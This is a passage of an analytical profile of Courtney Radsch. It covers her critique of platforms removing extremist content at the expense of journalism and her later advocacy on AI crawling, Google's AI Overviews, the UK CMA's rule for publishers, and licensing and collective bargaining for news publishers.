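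The legal scholar Danielle Citron observed in *Extremist Speech Compelled Conformity and Censorship Creep* (2018) that a national court can usually block material only in its own country, while terms of service apply worldwide. A company that tightens its rules to head off a European law therefore also tightens them for readers in Cairo.

Radsch also argued that removal does not work, since new accounts replace the old ones. But a Brookings study she cited found that suspending accounts did limit Islamic State's reach on Twitter, although it could also isolate the remaining followers and speed up their radicalisation. Her case that removal harms reporting is stronger. Jason Stern, a former CPJ researcher, told her that platforms began removing content much faster after Islamic State filmed its murders of the journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff in 2014, and that this changed research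 on possible war crimes in Syria. Reporters could rarely go there safely, so they depended on footage that others had posted.

Local reporters depended on the platforms even more. Radsch reported in an article for CPJ that Abdalaziz Alhamza and his fellow citizen journalists in Raqqa, Islamic State's Syrian capital, could reach a global audience only through Facebook and YouTube. They were covering Islamic State, whose propaganda the companies were trying to delete.

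Automation makes the confusion worse. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a shared database of digital fingerprints of images and videos that its member companies have removed. Companies can compare new uploads with these fingerprints, but a match doesn't show why someone posted the material, so it can't distinguish a reporter from a supporter. Company representatives told CPJ that a small alteration could also defeat the match, which means a propagandist could evade a system that still catches journalists. EFF, an American digital-rights group, highlighted cases in which anti-extremism rules had led to the removal of satire about a Hezbollah figure and records of the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

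### Christchurch and the case for speed

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. He had planned it for an online audience, so every copy of the video helped him, and a copy left up for a few hours can lead to thousands more. This is the best argument for fast removal, and it doesn't depend on a vague idea of extremism, because everyone knew which video was meant.

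In Paris that May, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and companies to "eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online". Ardern's premise was that technology companies have "both enormous power, and enormous responsibility", Columbia Journalism Review reported. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed, but the Trump administration refused, citing free speech.

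Facebook said it had acted within minutes to remove the video, and Google said it was "working vigilantly" on YouTube. Radsch accepted that violent propaganda was a real problem. In CPJ's *In wake of Christchurch, tech regulation in EU and Australia risks restricting journalism* (2019), she focused on two laws. The European Union was preparing to give companies one hour to remove terrorist content after an official notice, with fines of up to 4 per cent of annual revenue for systematic failure. Australia had taken five days to propose and pass a law with prison terms of up to three years for failing to remove violent material "expeditiously", a word it left undefined. Such rules punish companies for leaving up prohibited material but usually not for deleting news reports. Stanford CIS (2019), an American centre for internet law, warned that the Australian law gave platforms every incentive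 to remove coverage of the attack too.

Both laws made exceptions for journalism. The Australian exception covered people working "in a professional capacity as a journalist", and the European Parliament wanted companies to consider journalistic standards where the publisher had editorial responsibility. Neither exception clearly covers Alhamza's group or the Egyptian bloggers who did journalism but weren't professional journalists.

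In an interview with RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, Radsch argued that the media should regulate their own editorial decisions. She used her favourite example of lost news, an article about Islamic State's recruiting that the Australian site news.com.au took down in 2018. A government regulator forced the removal by threatening legal action, although the country's press council found the article to be in the public interest. The example does not quite fit her argument about companies, because this was ordinary state censorship.

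Over these years, she and CPJ sought judicial oversight, clear definitions, independent audits of what companies remove, and preservation of deleted material. Preservation seems the most practical of these safeguards because it lets a company act quickly and still keeps the evidence for reporters and courts. It helps news stories less, because a story may be worthless by the time someone restores it.

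New Zealand combined speed with access in another way. Its chief censor, David Shanks, ruled the attack video objectionable, which made it a crime to possess or distribute it, but he allowed access for certain reporters, experts and academics, according to GISWatch's *New Zealand*. A public official made that decision under a published law, which answers much of Radsch's objection. Such case-by-case rulings would be hard to make for the tens of thousands of posts that Islamic State and its supporters produced each day.

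### The GIFCT advisory committee

After leaving CPJ, Radsch joined GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee. She had already belonged to GIFCT's working group on transparency and to the Christchurch Call's advisory network. The Women's Media Center dates her appointment to the committee to 2022 but calls it the "International Advisory Council". GIFCT's *Governance* gives the correct name and no longer lists her as a member. Most committee members come from civil society, and the rest from governments and international bodies. They advise an operating board of technology companies, which makes the decisions.

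The committee's first formal report, GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), covers the year to July 2023. Members complained that they often could not tell which of their recommendations the board had accepted. The board had not consulted them about choosing a new executive director, despite repeated requests, and slow replies had especially discouraged the civil-society members. They also praised GIFCT's transparency reporting and said relations with the board were improving.

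The committee wanted more companies to join, especially small and high-risk ones, and worried that some existing members were cutting the staff who dealt with extremist content. Most of its demands had little to do with wrongful removals. The committee reported collectively, so Radsch's own position in these discussions is unknown.

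## Platform power and AI: the fellowships and the Open Markets Institute

After leaving CPJ, Radsch worked less on what platforms delete and more on how they affect news organisations' income. In June 2023 she was a fellow at UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, studying AI governance and journalism's growing dependence on platforms, according to Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Announces Dr. Courtney C. Radsch as Director* (2023), which mentions no other fellowship. Her newer biography at Brookings, a Washington research institute, adds nonresident fellowships at Brookings, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, so these probably began later. It also adds the Canadian Parliament and American state legislatures to the places where she has testified.

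A comment that her center sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition and consumer regulator, in 2025 shows how her focus had changed. The FTC had asked whether platforms deny or degrade service because of what people say, which was close to her question at CPJ. The center's answer, summarised in Open Markets Institute's *Center for Journalism and Liberty submits comment to FTC*, concentrated on the dominance of Meta, Google and X. A company that most readers go through to reach journalism can harm it by showing it to fewer people, even if the company deletes nothing.

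### The institute and its center

The Open Markets Institute is a non-profit led by executive director Barry Lynn, and its staff include journalists, lawyers and economists. It founded the Center for Journalism and Liberty in 2019 with a three-year grant from the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism that still supports the center. Radsch took over the center in June 2023. The announcement of her appointment mentions no predecessor.

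The center explains the upheaval in the news business differently from the UNESCO report Radsch edited in 2014, which attributed it mainly to technology. Open Markets Institute's *How to Fund Independent News Media in the 21st Century* attributes the crisis largely to 40 years of weak competition policy, and not to anything inherent in the internet. This probably goes too far, because newspapers also lost classified advertising to free websites such as Craigslist, and tougher antitrust enforcement would not have brought it back.

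In May 2026 the center became the Center for Media and Digital Governance (CMDG). Radsch explained in the Open Markets Institute's *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now The Center for Media* that the original threat had been platforms taking journalism's revenue and audiences, but that it now ran "through every layer of the stack", from cloud computing and AI to satellite communications. Her recent commentary has been similarly broad, covering a film-studio merger, platform designs that harm children and visa restrictions on foreign researchers.

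### Concentration and dependence

She starts from the claim that a few companies control search, online advertising, cloud computing and, increasingly, AI. Regulators and courts have accepted much of this. A US court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly, a ruling Google is appealing, and the European Commission fined the company €2.95 billion in September 2025 over advertising technology, according to PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study*. The EU has also designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as gatekeepers under its Digital Markets Act.

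The claim is weaker for AI itself. In the Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration*, Max von Thun, Radsch and Michelle Nie point to high barriers to entry and anticompetitive practices. But OpenAI is newer than Google and competes with it directly, and the French company Mistral lets anyone download a large model. Control of the computing power these companies need is probably better evidence for her case.

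She then argues that publishers can't easily stop dealing with these companies. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, calls this "compelled consent" because a newspaper has to let Google copy its pages so that readers can find them.

### Consent

For about 30 years, publishers have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, whether they may enter a site. Obeying it is voluntary. Most publishers let search engines in because the engines sent them readers. In *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (Brookings, 2025), Radsch argues that AI companies have ended this exchange by taking pages without sending readers back. The file also can't limit what a crawler's owner does with the pages.

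Radsch proposes opt-in consent, which would require AI companies to get permission before using a work. Under an opt-out system, a company may use a work until its owner objects. In 2019 the EU adopted a version of the opt-out for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of material. Britain proposed something similar in December 2024. Radsch objects that opt-out systems reverse copyright's usual default. She compares opt-in consent to European privacy law, which requires companies to ask before collecting personal data.

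She also has a practical reason, which is that publishers can't easily object to a crawler they don't know about. An anonymous media executive told her that Meta had almost finished building its own index of the web before disclosing it. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times pointed out that companies can scrape a site anonymously. An opt-in law would not stop anonymous scrapers either, but they would be in breach of it without the publisher having to object first.

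Some of the essay is less careful. Radsch writes that free use of anything online is "of course, not how copyright works", although American courts had not settled whether AI training counts as fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying. She also cites an estimate that AI companies had spent about $1 billion on content licences, or 0.1 per cent of their budgets. The percentage comes from dividing payments already made by more than a trillion dollars of future spending.

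A stricter consent rule could hurt small AI developers, who can't afford the licences that Google can. *Consent in crisis*, an audit of 14,000 web domains, found that publishers already place sharply different restrictions on different AI companies. Open Markets argues in a brief that the AI giants break copyright law and so gain an unfair advantage over competitors that obey it. This answers the concern well for a start-up that already pays for its data, but it doesn't help a university laboratory that can't afford to.

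Consent rules could also restrict lawful speech, because copyright law lets people report facts and, within limits, quote work without permission. Radsch hopes an opt-in rule would push companies to build tools like YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with a database of copyrighted works. But Content ID has much the same weakness as the automated matching of extremist videos that she criticised at CPJ, since a match can't show whether someone has copied a clip unlawfully or quoted it in a review.

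### AI Overviews and the missing choice

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by AI, above the links in its search results. Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and these summaries, so a publisher that blocked it to avoid the summaries would also disappear from search. A separate setting, Google-Extended, let publishers keep material out of products such as the Gemini assistant but did not cover the summaries. A publisher could also stop Google from showing any extract from a page, but then the ordinary link would appear without one too. In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska, a researcher at Columbia University, described publishers as "in a bind".

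The loss of clicks from staying in was hard to measure at first. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. But Google shows AI Overviews more often for some kinds of question, and people asking those questions might have clicked less anyway.

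The figure Radsch now cites, about 40 per cent fewer clicks, comes from a randomised experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 per cent of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 got Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

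On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, a fall of 38 per cent (39.8 per cent in the revised version of June 2026). On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The whole effect came from summaries at the very top of the page. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long visitors stayed or how quickly they left, although Google has argued that the remaining clicks are more valuable.

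The experiment is strong evidence, but its headline number covers only searches where summaries appeared, about 42 per cent of the total. The figures imply a loss of roughly 16 per cent of clicks across all searches. The experiment also counted clicks to every kind of website, including shops and reference works. An Open Markets summary of Radsch's argument describes the result as a 40 per cent cut in "publisher clicks", which a reader could easily take to mean that newspapers lost 40 per cent of their Google traffic, something the experiment did not measure.

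### The British rule

In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The regulator imposed one such rule on 3 June 2026 and gave its reasons in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

Google must let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search. They can do this for a whole section of a site or a single page. The control covers grounding, in which a model looks up pages to answer a question, and training, in which the model learns from them beforehand. Google does not have to remove what its models have already learned. It may not rank a publisher lower in ordinary results, in Britain or abroad, for opting out. It must also credit its sources clearly and give publishers figures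 on how often people see and click their links in the AI features.

The rule protects publishers based in any country, but only in answers shown to users in Britain. Most of it applies from 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the control for single pages.

Google objected that publishers might let it use their work for grounding, to keep their traffic, but refuse the training that makes the products possible. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, complained that Google would need consent where other AI developers only had to obey copyright law. The CMA replied to the center that its rule addresses Google's position in search. That seems right, because a publisher that blocks a smaller AI company does not lose search traffic.

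In the Open Markets Institute's *UK Publisher Protections a First in Holding Google Accountable*, Radsch called the CMA's decision "a meaningful first step". In *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab* (Radsch, 2026), she welcomed it for giving publishers real control. She has since argued that "weak publisher-by-publisher opt-outs" are not enough and that the evidence on lost clicks shows the need for opt-in consent, collective bargaining, payment and more transparency. The CMA did not adopt opt-in consent, collective bargaining or payment. Several publishers and trade groups had asked for opt-in consent, but the CMA kept the opt-out and said it would bring forward work on a fair exchange of value "if needed". It also declined to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, which many publishers preferred, because it judged the new controls equally effective and cheaper.

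The experiment supports her complaint about separate opt-outs. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write a summary from other sites and place it above that newspaper's link. Withdrawing protects the newspaper's work but probably won't win back many readers. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the publisher Bauer Media, made a different criticism in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. He said an opt-in system would require Google to persuade publishers to take part.

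### Licensing and collective bargaining

Finally, Radsch argues that publishers can't solve the problem by making separate deals. AI licensing agreements give AI companies permission to use published work, usually for payment. In April 2026 Radsch and Karina Montoya published a study of this market, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*. They conclude that copyright claims, one-off deals and voluntary promises are repeating the mistakes of the search and social media era. They also warn of "sloppification", a gradual decline in the quality of AI answers as the supply of good human work shrinks. This gives AI companies as a group a reason to pay for journalism, but each would still do better if its competitors paid instead.

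Her May 2026 white paper, described in Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI*, covers privately run content markets, including that of Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of websites. In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced a system in which AI companies paid each time they copied a page. A year later, PPC Land reported, Cloudflare declared this system inadequate and proposed paying publishers only when their work appeared in an answer. The new method may well be better, but publishers relying on the first had to accept a private company's decision to change it, and Radsch wants to avoid that kind of dependence.

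Collective bargaining would let publishers negotiate as a group, which competition law might otherwise treat as price-fixing. Google can do without one newspaper much more easily than without all of them.

Agarwal and Sen doubt that payment would be enough. Large publishers may get deals while small ones lack the bargaining power, and a licence fee does not replace the subscribers and reader data that come with visits. Collective bargaining would partly help small publishers, though members would still have to agree on how to divide the money, and it would not make up for the lost subscribers and data. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* adds that fees could make publishers structurally dependent on Google. That objection is awkward for Radsch, whose whole case is about dependence, and it may be why she combines payment with antitrust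 enforcement.

A platform can also respond to a payment law by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada in 2023 when it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram rather than pay under the new Online News Act. Critics of such laws see the ban as proof that the laws backfire. Radsch thinks it shows the danger of letting technology companies control access to journalism. Both can be true, but her view doesn't solve the problem for Canadian newspapers that have lost their Facebook readers. A threat to drop news is probably less credible from Google, which needs other people's pages to search and summarise.

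Open Markets has extended the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In June 2026 Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow there, asked in the institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* whether agents would serve their users or the companies behind them. The institute warned in another report that autumn that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. The risk for publishers is that an agent reads the article and the user never visits the site. Google announced in May 2026 that it was building agents into search, and the CMA has said it will watch how this affects publishers.

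### Influence on the rules

CMDG says it was "at the forefront" of urging the CMA to act, and its participation, at least, is on record. In a February submission to the CMA's investigation of Google, Open Markets Institute (2025) asked the regulator to consider forcing the company to sell Chrome and Android. The CMA's publisher rule does not require such a sale. KGI, a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, similarly criticised the CMA's proposals for leaving in place the agreements that make Google the default search engine on other companies' products.

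There is much less evidence that Radsch's center influenced the rule. The CMA's decision cites dozens of responses to its consultation, including those of the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian's publisher, but does not name Open Markets. After the consultation, the CMA extended the control to fine-tuning, a late stage of training, and the responses it cites for that change came mostly from publishers and their trade associations. Radsch's center may have helped make the general case earlier, but the rule would probably be much the same without the center's work.

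Open Markets Institute joined a brief in a federal appeals court defending a California law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. Radsch also issued a statement when the lower house of the state's legislature passed a separate bill on copyright transparency. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' work for AI. Davies and Cohen, in their own submission to the CMA, quote the Commission's concern that publishers can't refuse this use "without losing access to Google Search". Radsch made the same argument, but so did publishers on both sides of the Atlantic.
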